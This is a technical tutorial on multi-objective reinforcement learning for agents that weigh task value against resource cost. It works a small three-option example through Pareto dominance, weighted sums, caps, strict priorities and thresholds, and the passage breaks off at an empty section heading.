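# Multi-dimensional reward: learning with several goals or a limit on resources

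## Background: a reward with more than one part

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that makes decisions, learns by trial and error from a numerical signal called the reward. In the standard version, the reward is one number per step, and the agent learns to collect as much of it as it can. Multi-objective reinforcement learning replaces that number with a list of numbers, one for each thing the designer cares about. Often the list has two entries, one for how well the agent does its task and one for how much energy, time, money or computation it uses. Designers of language-model agents routinely have to consider both, because every tool call, such as a web search or running a piece of code, uses resources. In *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) criticise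 training methods for such agents for mostly maximising the accuracy of the final answer and neglecting the number of tool calls used to reach it.

### The single-number model

The usual mathematical model of a decision-making agent is the Markov decision process (MDP). Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, build it from six ingredients:

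- a set of states, the situations in which the agent can find itself;
- a set of actions;
- a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward function R(s, a, s′), the reward the agent can expect for that step;
- a probability distribution over starting states;
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, which sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones.

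"Markov" refers to the transition function: the chances of the next state depend on the current state and action, and on nothing earlier.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in a given state, while a stochastic one may pick at random. The return is the total reward over an episode, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is the discount. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 at the third step adds 8.1. When episodes have a fixed end, researchers usually omit the discount and add up the rewards. The value of a policy, V, is its expected return, averaged over the randomness in the environment and the policy.

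Two facts make this model tractable. Some policy is always optimal, and among the optimal ones there is always a deterministic policy that looks only at the current state. The value of behaving optimally from state s also obeys the Bellman optimality equation:

V\*(s) = maxₐ Σ T(s, a, s′) · [R(s, a, s′) + γV\*(s′)], with the sum running over next states s′.

In words, the best value achievable now is the value of taking the best action and behaving optimally afterwards. Many standard learning algorithms solve this equation from experience.

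### From an instruction to a vector

Take the instruction "do the task, and use as little as possible". It mentions two quantities, task value and resource use. The agent should raise the first and lower the second, and since the convention in reinforcement learning is to maximise, resource use enters with a minus sign. Each step then yields a pair:

rₜ = (task value gained at step t, −resources used at step t).

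Adding the pairs component by component over an episode gives a return that is also a pair, made up of total task value and the negative of total use. A multi-objective Markov decision process (MDP) differs from an ordinary MDP only in its reward function, which returns a vector reward of two or more numbers instead of a single number. The value of a policy is therefore a vector too.

Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test problem in the field, has a two-part reward. The agent steers a submarine through a grid towards treasures. In *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (2023), the first component is the value of the treasure in the current cell, or zero if the cell is empty, and the second is −1 at every step.

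The rest of the text uses an even smaller example. An agent can do nothing (course A), attempt the task with few resources (course B) or make a full attempt (course C). The cost can stand for tool calls, minutes or kilowatt-hours. There is no discounting.

| Course | Task value | Cost | Return vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: do nothing | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| B: frugal attempt | 4 | 3 | (4, −3) |
| C: full attempt | 10 | 6 | (10, −6) |

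C could be six steps that each use one unit, with the value arriving at the last step. The rewards would be five of (0, −1) followed by one of (10, −1), which add up to (10, −6). Similarly, B could be two steps of (0, −1) followed by one of (4, −1).

### Dominance and the Pareto front

Some vectors are easy to compare. Suppose the agent could also make a clumsy attempt with value 3 and cost 4. B has a higher value and a lower cost, so anyone who wants more value and less cost would prefer B. This is an example of Pareto dominance, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good in every component and strictly better in at least one.

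None of A, B and C dominates another, because value rises from A to B to C while the cost component gets worse. All three are therefore Pareto-optimal, and the set of their return vectors, {(0, 0), (4, −3), (10, −6)}, is the Pareto front. Roijers and colleagues use "front" for the policies themselves, whereas *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (Mone, Osika and colleagues, 2026) calls the policies the Pareto set and keeps "front" for their return vectors. The distinction matters in practice. In that paper's variant of Deep Sea Treasure, policies whose vectors are next to each other on the front send the submarine to opposite sides of the map, and the vectors don't show this difference.

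Evaluators of deployed agents now draw such fronts from measurements. *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, plots each combination of a language model and the software that runs it by success rate and average number of steps. The highest accuracy did not require the most steps. The model Kimi K3 under the DeepAgents software reached the top band in roughly half the steps that an older style of prompting needed for similar scores. Each software package counts steps in its own way, so comparisons across packages are rough. The benchmark keeps a combination on its front if no alternative is both faster and more accurate. Taken literally, that test is looser than dominance. In the example, B dominates an attempt with value 4 and cost 5, because B has the same value at a lower cost. The attempt would still pass the benchmark's test, because B's value is not higher.

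B is Pareto-optimal only among deterministic policies. If the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between A and C, it gains 5 and spends 3 on average. That is more value than B for the same cost, so the coin toss dominates B. Roijers and colleagues prove more generally that, in discounted problems where random mixtures count as policies, mixtures of a limited set of deterministic policies are enough to build the whole front. Randomising is not always acceptable, though, and they mention medical treatment as a case where a coin toss may be inappropriate. Each episode also follows either A or C, so no single episode delivers the average of (5, −3).

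### Why "the best policy" stops making sense

With one number per policy, any two policies can be compared, and either one value is higher or they are equal. Vectors give only a partial ordering, meaning that some pairs of policies have no order. Such pairs can't be treated as ties. A has no order with B or with the clumsy attempt, which has both more value and more cost than A. If "no order" meant "equally good", B and the clumsy attempt would both be as good as A and therefore as good as each other, but B dominates the clumsy attempt.

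A best policy can exist even when policies are only partially ordered. Scalar theory also has a partial order if one policy counts as better than another only when its value is at least as high from every state. Many pairs of policies then can't be compared, because each does better from a different state. But with scalar rewards, some policy is guaranteed to be at least as good as all the others from every state, and "the best policy" refers to it. Vector returns carry no such guarantee, and in the example no policy is at least as good as all the others.

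The algorithms use the Bellman equation, which takes the maximum of several values. The set {(0, 0), (4, −3), (10, −6)} has no largest member, so an agent choosing between the three courses of action has no single value to pass back to earlier states. It must either pass back the whole set or use one of several kinds of scalarisation, a rule that turns each vector into a single number.

With a multi-dimensional reward, a simple policy is also no longer guaranteed to be enough. Roijers and colleagues adapt an example that White published in 1982. There is one state and there are three actions, with rewards (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), and the agent acts forever. At γ = 0.9, always taking the third action returns (10, 10), while alternating between the first two returns about (15.8, 14.2), which is higher in both parts. A deterministic policy that looks only at the current state cannot alternate,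 because the state never changes. To do well, the agent has to keep track of time or randomise, neither of which is ever necessary in a scalar MDP.

If all we know about the user is that more of each component is better, the agent can discard every dominated policy, because a dominated policy is never the only right choice. The remaining policies form the Pareto front, and any of them might be right for some user.

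### Where the idea came from

Work on sequential decisions with vector returns goes back at least to Brown and Strauch in 1965. It entered reinforcement learning in 1998 with Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári, in *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning*. They start from Leibniz's ass, a hungry animal midway between two plates of food. If it walks to one plate, a thief may take the other, so it guards both and starves. Eating and guarding are separate objectives, and they observe that comparing policies "becomes problematic" once returns are vectors. They considered several remedies, including weighted sums and Pareto-optimality, and built their theory on a fixed total ordering. Their main case is the lexicographic order, which compares policies on the main criterion and uses the next one only to break ties. For the three courses, this order picks C if task value comes first and A if thrift comes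 first.

Their experiment was an early case of weighing performance against resource use. A program learned tic-tac-toe with winning (or at least drawing) as the first criterion and finishing quickly as the second. Against a fully random opponent, its wins took 3.28 steps on average, compared with 4.19 for a learner trained only on the result of the game. It also won more often, though only partly because of the second criterion. Untried moves started with a step count of zero, which led the program to explore more. When the researchers added explicit exploration to the single-criterion learner, it did about as well.

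Ten years later, Barrett and Narayanan (2008), in *Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria*, listed "achieving performance while keeping costs low" first among their motivating problems. They dropped the fixed ordering and looked for every policy that is optimal under some weighting of the components. In their example, a guinea pig is in a maze with four stashes of hay and carrot, worth (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.7, 0.4). As with B, no other stash dominates the last one, but no weighting of hay against carrot selects it.

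### How a resource cost differs from a second goal

Much of the literature is about problems with several task goals. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, give the example of a reservoir whose operator wants hydroelectric power, water for irrigation and a low risk of flooding. The same formalism applies to a single task and the resources it uses, but the geometry and the timing are different.

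Inaction shows the difference most clearly. In the guinea pig's maze, staying put earns (0, 0), and every stash dominates that. When the second component is a cost, no policy can score above zero on it, so only a policy that produced value at zero cost could dominate inaction. Unless the task allows such a policy, doing nothing is on the Pareto front. *Bandits with Knapsacks* (Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2013), a study of repeated choice under limited supplies, includes this option as a "null arm", an action that earns no reward and consumes no resource other than time.

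Time is the exception, because it passes even when the agent does nothing. An idle submarine in Deep Sea Treasure still receives a reward of −1 per step. In Minecart, another test problem, mining and accelerating use fuel on top of a constant consumption at every step, so waiting uses less fuel but still uses some. An agent can avoid using resources like these only by stopping at once or never starting, if the rules allow it.

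Designers can also define the resource-use component so that doing nothing no longer scores best. Li and colleagues reward tool use by exp(−α·|N − N\*|), where N is the number of calls the agent made, N\* is the smallest number in any successful attempt found so far, and α sets how severe the penalty is. As written, the formula gives the same low score to an agent that makes no calls and one that makes six when the question needs three.

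The other difference is timing. A cost accrues at nearly every step, whereas task value often arrives only at the end, if at all. Discounting then reduces the value more than the cost. If course C takes 100 steps, with its cost of 6 spread evenly and its value of 10 arriving at the last step, a discount factor of γ = 0.99 shrinks the return vector from (10, −6) to about (3.7, −3.8). At one unit of value per unit of resource, the attempt is worth more than it costs without discounting, but less with it. *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports a similar effect in simulated walkers penalised for time and energy use, where the optimal policy for some distances and discount factors is to stand still.

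## Five ways to ask an agent to use few resources

The instruction "do the task, and use as little as possible" can mean at least five things: a penalty for each unit used, a cap on average use, a cap on use in every episode, a strict order of priority, or a minimum task value. The instruction alone doesn't specify a point on the Pareto front, because the best policy depends on which of these the designer chooses.

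Let v be the task value and c the resources used in one episode, and let E[v] and E[c] be their averages over many episodes under a given policy. The table applies the five requests to courses A, B and C, whose return vectors are (0, 0), (4, −3) and (10, −6). The agent may also randomize between courses.

| Request | Formula | Best choice | Average value | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of 1 per unit | maximise E[v] − 1·E[c] | C | 10 | 6 |
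| Price of 2 per unit | maximise E[v] − 2·E[c] | A | 0 | 0 |
| Cap on average use | maximise E[v] with E[c] ≤ 3 | A or C, on a coin toss | 5 | 3 |
| Cap in every episode | maximise E[v] with c ≤ 3 every time | B | 4 | 3 |
| Strict priority, task first | maximise E[v], then minimise E[c] among ties | C | 10 | 6 |
| Strict priority, resources first | minimise E[c], then maximise E[v] among ties | A | 0 | 0 |
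| Floor on average value | minimise E[c] with E[v] ≥ 4 | C with probability 0.4, otherwise A | 4 | 2.4 |
| Floor in every episode | minimise E[c] with v ≥ 4 every time | B | 4 | 3 |

Taken literally, "as little as possible" means that saving resources takes priority over completing the task, so the agent should do nothing. Hardly anyone who assigns a task wants that, and the designer has to work out which of the other formulas the user means.

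### A price on each unit

The weight λ is the amount of task value that one unit of resource is worth. At λ = 1, C scores 10 − 6 = 4, B scores 1 and A scores 0. At λ = 2, B and C both score −2, so A has the highest score with 0. The next section works out which course scores highest at each value of λ.

A price sets no limit on total use. At a price of 1 per unit, an agent should use 90 units to complete a task worth 100. A price suits resources that the user can buy in any quantity at a known rate, such as electricity. In *Managing Power Consumption and Performance of Computing Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Tesauro and colleagues trained a controller to set the processor speed of web servers, using a reward that depended on both application performance and power consumption. Any such single reward implies an exchange rate between the two, although the rate need not be constant.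 The learned policies clearly outperformed hand-designed ones.

### A cap on average use or on every episode

A cap on average use makes the task a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), in which the agent maximises one expected return while keeping other expected returns within limits. Suppose the agent takes C with probability p and A otherwise. It then averages 10p in value and 6p in resource use. Under a cap of 3, p can be at most 0.5, which gives the coin toss that dominates B. C yields about 1.67 units of value per unit of resource and B about 1.33, so the best mix leaves B out. If the designer rules out random choice, B becomes the best option. A later section explains how an agent can learn to stay within an average cap.

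A budget caps resource use in every episode. This rules out the coin toss, because C exceeds the cap whenever it comes up. Only A and B remain, and B is worth more. Guaranteeing that every episode stays within the cap lowers the value by one unit compared with capping the average.

An average cap often suits a limit on money. A company that allows 3,000 units for 1,000 tasks a month cares about the total, so one expensive task does no harm if others are cheap. But meeting the cap on average doesn't guarantee that each month's total stays within the limit. If the agent tosses a fair coin for each task, it will overspend in nearly half of all months, usually by less than 100 units. To meet a hard monthly limit, it has to track its spending across tasks. McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, notes that researchers treat a limit on the combined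 cost of all episodes as a separate problem, called a knapsack constraint.

Batteries and token limits call for a budget on each run. A robot stops when its battery is flat, even if yesterday's trip was short, and a language model that reaches its maximum output length stops mid-sentence, however brief its other answers were. If the robot can recharge on the way, the limit must also hold at every moment. A robot with a battery capacity of 3 units can't use 4, recharge 2 and use 1 more, even though its net use is 3. McMahan calls this an "anytime" constraint. Data centres also limit power from moment to moment, and *A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Performance-aware Reduction in Power Consumption* (2023) explores how a learned policy could set such caps on individual compute nodes.

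Designers can also limit how often the agent exceeds a resource limit. Suppose it may use more than 3 units in at most one episode in five. The best policy then takes C in a fifth of episodes and B in the rest, for an average value of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2. Average resource use rises to 3.6 units, because this chance constraint doesn't limit the size of an overrun.

The choice of cap also affects how hard it is to find the best policy. When the agent may randomise, linear programming finds the best policy under an average cap in polynomial time. Under a budget or a chance constraint, the problem is NP-hard, so no known polynomial-time algorithm solves every case exactly. McMahan's algorithm avoids this difficulty by letting the agent exceed the limit slightly.

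### Strict priority

Strict priority ranks vectors in lexicographic order, the way a dictionary orders words. The vector (u₁, u₂) beats (w₁, w₂) if u₁ > w₁, or if u₁ = w₁ and u₂ > w₂.

If minimizing resource use comes first, the agent begins by discarding every policy that uses more than the minimum. Doing nothing uses no resources, so this rules out any policy that attempts the task with even a small probability. Taking C once in a thousand episodes, for example, uses 0.006 units per episode on average. Only A remains, so the agent never compares task values. The result would be the same if C were worth a million and used a thousandth of a unit. A cap of zero has the same effect.

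Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, saw something similar in a grid world. Their agents earned a reward for reaching a goal quickly and incurred a cost for entering unsafe squares, and at each step the environment had a 10% chance of moving them in a random direction. Three learners were designed to minimise cost first and maximise reward second. One of them, which chose actions by estimating their values, earned no reward but did best by that order of priorities, because it was the safest of all the algorithms tested. The other two, which adjusted their policies directly, were less safe but collected the most reward of any algorithm.

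Putting the task first avoids this collapse, but the agent then considers cost only when choosing between courses of equal value. If a fourth course had value 10 and cost 5, the agent would prefer it to C. It would reject a course with value 9.99 and cost 1, because no saving can make up for the missing 0.01. This ordering works best when many policies achieve the same maximum value. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) gives the example of an agent that must reach a goal and, as a second priority, should take as little time as possible. If several routes are certain to reach the goal, the agent takes the fastest. If one route succeeds 99.9% of the time and another always succeeds, the agent takes the second, however slow it is.

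Strict priority has practical advantages. The designer doesn't have to set a penalty for resource use or a limit on it, which helps when nobody knows in advance how few resources the task needs. Shakerinava and colleagues also prove that, with suitable discounting, there is a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state, whereas the best policy under a cap on average use may have to choose actions at random and may depend on where the agent starts. But they consider strict priority appropriate only when the user refuses any trade between the objectives, which they say may be uncommon. Such refusal is probably uncommon for resources, since most users would give up a little quality for a large saving.

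*Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, 2015) considers semi-autonomous cars, where the scarce resource is the driver's effort. For a tired driver, it ranks the goals strictly, with roads on which the car can drive itself first and travel time second. The car still moves under this ranking because it has to reach its destination. For a rested driver, travel time comes first, but the car may accept a somewhat slower route that needs less manual driving.

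### A floor on task value, and thresholded priority

With a floor, the agent must achieve a set value while using as few resources as possible. If every episode must be worth at least 4, both B and C qualify, and B uses less. If only the average must reach 4, the agent can take C with probability 0.4 and otherwise do nothing. Its average value is then 0.4 × 10 = 4 and its average resource use is 0.4 × 6 = 2.4, which is 0.6 less than B uses. But on average, six episodes in ten produce nothing. An operator who measures total output may not mind this, but it will matter to a user who is waiting for one particular answer.

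Data centres often work to a floor, a minimum level of performance they must maintain while saving resources. Das, Kephart and colleagues (2008), at IBM, built a prototype that saved energy by turning off servers while aiming to meet specified performance objectives. Gabor and colleagues had earlier proposed a floor for Leibniz's ass, which should eat enough to stay alive while letting thieves take as few plates as possible.

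They added this floor to a lexicographic order by capping the first criterion at a threshold, a method now known as thresholded lexicographic ordering. *gTLO* (Dornheim, 2022) describes a version in which the agent replaces each estimated value Q with min(Q, t), where t is the threshold for that objective, and then compares the results in order of priority. The last objective has no threshold.

With a threshold of 4 on task value, the clipped values of A, B and C are 0, 4 and 4. B and C tie, and B wins because it uses fewer resources. A threshold of 5 gives 0, 4 and 5, so C wins. The method can also put resources first. With a threshold of −3 on the resource component, A and B both clip to −3 while C stays at −6, and B beats A on task value. Thresholding therefore reproduces a floor on task value when the task comes first and a cap on resource use when resources come first, and putting resources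 first no longer forces the agent to do nothing.

A threshold differs from a true constraint when the agent can't reach the required level. No course meets a floor of 12, so the constrained problem has no solution, but the thresholded order still selects C, which comes closest.

Wray and colleagues also soften strict priority by letting the agent fall short of the best achievable value by a fixed amount, called slack. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, compare slack with a threshold for the length of a journey. "In 30 minutes" is a threshold, while "at most 20% slower than the fastest I could" is slack. In the example with B and C, C has a value of 10, so a slack of 6 allows any option with a value of at least 4, including B. Slack is useful when the designer knows how much loss is tolerable but not how well the agent can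 do.

### Why these orders are hard to learn

Strict priority depends on exact ties, but a learner's estimates are noisy. Two actions both worth 10 may be estimated at 10.003 and 9.998, and the agent then chooses between them based on noise and ignores the cost. Skalse and colleagues therefore count actions as tied if their values differ by less than a tolerance. Their proof that the learner finds the optimal policy requires this tolerance to be smaller than the smallest gap between the true values of any two actions, which the designer usually can't know in advance. If the tolerance is too large, the agent treats real differences in task value as ties.

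The slack allowed at each step must be much smaller than the total slack, because small losses add up. If an agent gives up η at every step, its discounted loss can reach η + γη + γ²η + … = η/(1 − γ). To keep the total within δ, Wray and colleagues allow (1 − γ)δ per step. With γ = 0.99 and a total slack of 2, that leaves 0.02 per step. The agent must then refuse an action that loses 0.05, even if the action would save a lot of resources and the loss would occur only once. Tercan and Prabhu consider such bounds generally too tight to express what users want.

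Thresholds cause a deeper problem, because the Bellman equation no longer holds once the agent compares clipped values. Tercan and Prabhu show the effects in a maze where the first objective is to reach a goal and the second is to avoid bad tiles. Suppose the goal is worth 10, the threshold is 10 and γ = 0.9. Only the last move reaches the threshold. The move before it is worth 9 and the one before that 8.1, so until the last move the agent pursues only the first objective and ignores the tiles. Without discounting, every move is worth 10 because the agent can always reach the goal later, so nothing makes it arrive. A second objective that penalises time hides this flaw by pushing the agent to finish, but a penalty on tool calls would not, because the agent can wait without making any.

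The method also fails when the thresholded quantity builds up during an episode. Suppose the cap is 3 and the agent has already used 2 units. It will treat an action that leads to 3 more as acceptable, for a total of 5, because it compares only future use with the threshold. Dornheim therefore restricts the method to episodes of finite length in which the thresholded rewards arrive only at the end. A floor on task value often meets that condition, but a cap on resources seldom does unless the agent also tracks what it has used. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which applied thresholded priorities to driving, recommends its algorithm only where small local errors in the policy are tolerable.

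Tercan and Prabhu propose adjusting the policy directly instead of ranking actions by clipped values. Their algorithm improves the most important objective that is still below its threshold, and modifies each update so that it shouldn't harm more important objectives.

### Finding out which request is meant

Users rarely think in these formulas, so a designer will learn more from concrete choices:

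- Would you accept a result worth 9.9 at a cost of 1 instead of a result worth 10 at a cost of 6? Anyone who says yes doesn't want strict task-first priority.
- If each extra unit kept gaining more than it cost, would you ever want the agent to stop? If not, a price is enough. If so, there is a cap.
- Can one task use what another has saved? If it can, the cap applies to the average or the total. Hayes and colleagues make the same distinction for a daily commute, where a traveller may want to balance time and money over many trips or on each one.
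- Is some result good enough, so that anything better isn't worth paying for? That is a floor, and the designer should then ask whether every episode has to reach it.
- What should the agent do if it can't stay within the limit? It could stop, ask for more, or come as close as possible.

The person who bears the consequences should answer these questions. Zhan and Cao (2021), in *Efficient Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning via Multiple-Gradient Descent*, point out that weights and priority orders both burden whoever has to specify them. In practice, the engineer often specifies them while writing the reward function. Hayes and colleagues object that engineers then have to guess both what the decision-makers prefer and how the agent will respond to the numbers.

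## Weighted sums: what a fixed price on resources can select

A weighted sum, or linear scalarisation, combines several objectives into one number by giving each a fixed positive weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, describe it as the most common method in multi-objective learning. With task value v and cost c, the score is w₁v − w₂c. Dividing by w₁ leaves the ranking of policies unchanged and gives v − pc, where p = w₂/w₁ is the price of one unit of resource. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give a price of 1, weights of 0.4 and 0.6 a price of 1.5, and weights of 0.1 and 0.9 a price of 9, so equal steps in the weights produce very unequal steps in the price.

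### Why it is the default

A weighted sum keeps rewards additive over time. The agent can price each step as it happens, and the priced steps add up to the priced total:

w · E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …] = E[w·r₁ + γ(w·r₂) + γ²(w·r₃) + …]

Course C earns (0, −1) five times and then (10, −1). At a price of 1, those rewards become −1 five times and then 9, which sum to 4, the same as 10 − 6. An agent two steps into course C has spent 2 units whatever it does next, so it can compare only future rewards. The Bellman equation therefore holds for the priced rewards. Roijers and colleagues conclude that standard single-reward methods apply, and that for any fixed weights some deterministic policy that looks only at the current state is optimal.

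Sometimes a fixed price is also what the user wants. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a mine that yields several minerals, each with a market price per kilo. The owner cares about the money, which is the sum of the amounts mined, weighted by their prices.

### Positive weights give Pareto-optimal policies

Suppose a policy with returns V has the highest weighted sum, and some other policy with returns V′ dominates it. Then V′ᵢ ≥ Vᵢ for every component i, with a strict inequality for at least one. It follows that

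Σ wᵢ(V′ᵢ − Vᵢ) > 0,

because no term is negative and at least one is positive. The second policy then has a higher weighted sum than the first, which contradicts the assumption. So no policy dominates the one with the highest score.

The proof assumes that every weight is positive. At a price of zero, an attempt with value 10 and cost 8 ties with C, although C dominates it. The proof also assumes that the agent finds the true maximum, which training doesn't always achieve, as a later section describes. Even when both assumptions hold, the guarantee is modest, because doing nothing is Pareto-optimal in the example and an agent that never starts the task therefore satisfies it.

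### No price selects course B

But some Pareto-optimal policies do not have the highest score at any price. At price p, courses A, B and C score 0, 4 − 3p and 10 − 6p. B beats A only if 4 − 3p > 0, which means p < 4/3. B beats C only if 4 − 3p > 10 − 6p, which means p > 2. No price meets both conditions, so B never has the highest score. C scores highest when p is below 5/3, and A does when p is above 5/3.

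| Price | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Best course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | C |
| 1.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 | C |
| 5/3 | 0 | −1 | 0 | A and C tie |
| 1.8 | 0 | −1.4 | −0.8 | A |
| 2.5 | 0 | −3.5 | −5 | A |

A graph shows why no price selects B. With cost on the horizontal axis and value on the vertical axis, A is at (0, 0), B at (3, 4) and C at (6, 10). At price p, all points with the same score lie on a straight line of slope p, and higher lines have higher scores. The best course is therefore the last point the line touches as it slides upwards. That point is C if the slope is below 5/3 and A if it is above 5/3. The line from A to C has a slope of exactly 5/3 and a height of 5 at cost 3. B is one unit below that line, at a height of 4, so it is never the last point touched, whatever the slope.

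In this literature, the convex hull is the set of policies that are best for at least one choice of weights. Here it contains A and C. Pareto-optimal points that fall below the surface joining the hull's points are called unsupported. B is unsupported, and so was the guinea pig's stash worth (0.7, 0.4).

The slopes also show that a price can select B, the middle option, only when returns diminish. Here the first 3 units of resource add 4 units of value and the next 3 add 6, so any price low enough to justify the first 3 units also justifies the next 3. If B had a value of 6, the first 3 units would add 6 and the next 3 only 4, and every price between 4/3 and 2 would select B. A fixed price therefore works badly when a task needs many resources to get started or yields value only near the end, which is common when an agent has to gather information before it can answer.

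The gap does not matter to a user who would exchange value and resources at a fixed rate, because B is the wrong choice at every rate. It can matter to other users, as Roijers and colleagues show with the mine example. One site has only the first mineral, another has only the second, and a third has smaller amounts of both. The owner may prefer the third site because it partly satisfies two groups of clients, even if no pair of prices would favour it. An owner with this preference has a non-linear utility function, which a weighted sum misrepresents.

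### Fronts that weights miss

Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues (2008) brought this problem to the attention of reinforcement learning researchers in *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts*. They argued that scalarisation is fundamentally limited as a way to find Pareto-optimal policies, and supplied three test problems with known fronts so that others could count what a method missed.

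Weighted sums can miss most of the Pareto-optimal policies, as they do in Deep Sea Treasure. According to *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022), its front has ten points and is concave, so the points between the two ends lie below the line joining them, as B does. Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé (2013), in *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, trained a learner on it with 11 weightings, from all the weight on treasure to all the weight on time. The learner found two of the ten Pareto-optimal policies. One went to the nearest treasure, worth 1 and one step away, and the other to the farthest, worth 124 and 19 steps away. It settled on these two after about 100 rounds of training and found the same two in all 50 repetitions, so bad luck doesn't explain why it missed the other eight.

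The first seven weightings all produced the long trip and the last four all produced the short one, with the switch between time weights of 0.6 and 0.7. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.9, the long trip has a discounted treasure of about 18.6 and a discounted time of about 8.6, while the short trip has 1 of each. The two tie when each step counts as much as (18.6 − 1)/(8.6 − 1) ≈ 2.3 units of treasure, which is a time weight of just under 0.7, consistent with the experiment. Without discounting, they would tie at 123/18 ≈ 6.8, a time weight of 0.87. The discount factor can therefore change which end of the front a given weight selects.

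Some researchers have changed the test problem instead of the method. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that two policies are enough to cover every weighting on the original map. Its experiments use a redrawn map on which each treasure is the best target for about a tenth of all weightings. Success on the new map shows that a learner can follow changing weights, but it is not evidence that weighted sums can recover the original front.

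### Why raising a penalty can end in inaction

Suppose an engineer finds that the agent uses too many resources and raises the penalty per unit in small steps. At penalties of 1, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6, the agent takes course C and uses 6 units every time. At 1.7 it does nothing. The engineer tries 1.65 and gets 6 units again, then 1.68 and gets none. Further trials locate the jump more precisely but never produce an agent that uses 3 units. The agent is maximising its reward correctly at every setting, even though the jump looks like a bug in the training code.

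Hayes and colleagues call this kind of tuning "a semi-blind manual process". They point out that doubling the reward for a power plant's output may not double its average output, because outcomes need not change in proportion to the weights. An engineer who stops at the first acceptable policy also never learns how much better the untried ones were.

Estimation errors make the jump harder to interpret. Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2025) observe in *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* that with a weighted sum, an error just large enough to make the agent choose the wrong action lowers the score by no more than the size of the error. But such an error can still change behaviour greatly. At a price of 1.65, C scores 0.1 and A scores 0, so an error slightly above 0.1 is enough to switch the agent from a full attempt to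 none.

When an agent handles many kinds of task, its average resource use can hide the jumps. Suppose half of its tasks are like the example and the other half are worth twice as much at every level of effort. C stops being worthwhile at a price of 5/3 for the ordinary tasks and 10/3 for the valuable ones. At a price of 2, the agent makes a full attempt at every valuable task and ignores every ordinary one. Its average use falls from 6 to 3, the same as if it had cut its use to 3 on every task. Designers can't distinguish these cases from the average alone, so they should also check how often the agent does nothing.

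Van Moffaert and colleagues saw the same kind of inaction in a second test problem, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to escape a valley. The learner tries to minimise the time taken, the number of accelerations and the number of reversals. When time had a weight below 0.2, the car did not get out within the limit of 500 steps, because the learner mainly avoided accelerations and reversals, which a car can do by hardly moving.

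### What random choice rescues

In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Lu, Herman and Yu prove that the set of achievable returns is convex if the agent may choose actions at random. This means every point on the straight line between two achievable returns is also achievable. They dispute the idea that weighted sums cannot find the whole front, and trace it to a belief, held for more than a decade, that the set has an irregular shape.

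One of their two proofs uses a result from the theory of constrained decision problems. Each policy has a set of frequencies, which measure how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less because of discounting. The policy's return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. For any two policies, some stochastic policy has exactly the average of their frequencies, so its return is the average of their returns.

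Convexity matters because, at any Pareto-optimal point of a convex set, one can draw a straight line (or a plane, with three objectives) that touches the set there and has the whole set on one side. The slope of that line gives the weights. Lu and colleagues conclude that every Pareto-optimal return has the highest weighted sum for some choice of weights, some of which may be zero. For episodes of fixed length, Qiu and colleagues show that the set of returns is a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners, and that strictly positive weights yield all the Pareto-optimal policies and no others. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) adds that deterministic policies can reach all the corners.

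In the example, the achievable averages fill the triangle with corners A, B and C. Its upper edge runs from A to C, and every point on that edge is Pareto-optimal. At a price of 5/3, courses A and C both score 0, so every mixture of them also scores 0. Nothing else scores higher, so the fair coin toss is optimal at that price.

For users who care only about averages and accept random choice, the theorem shows that weighted sums can in principle reach every Pareto-optimal outcome. Missing B is no loss to these users, because the coin toss dominates it and so takes it off the Pareto front. B still scores −1 at a price of 5/3, and no price selects it.

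The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues discussed the advantages of mixing policies at random in *Constructing stochastic mixture policies for episodic multiobjective reinforcement learning tasks* (2009), only a year after the paper on the limitations of scalarisation. Ding and colleagues likewise accept that weights can find policies to combine when random choice is acceptable, but they study deterministic policies because some applications may allow nothing else. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a dam whose policy includes some chance of opening the gates and draining the reservoir onto a town, which a good average would not excuse. A user who needs every episode to produce something within 3 units has a milder form of the same problem, because the coin toss never gives that user what B does.

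### Ties and end points

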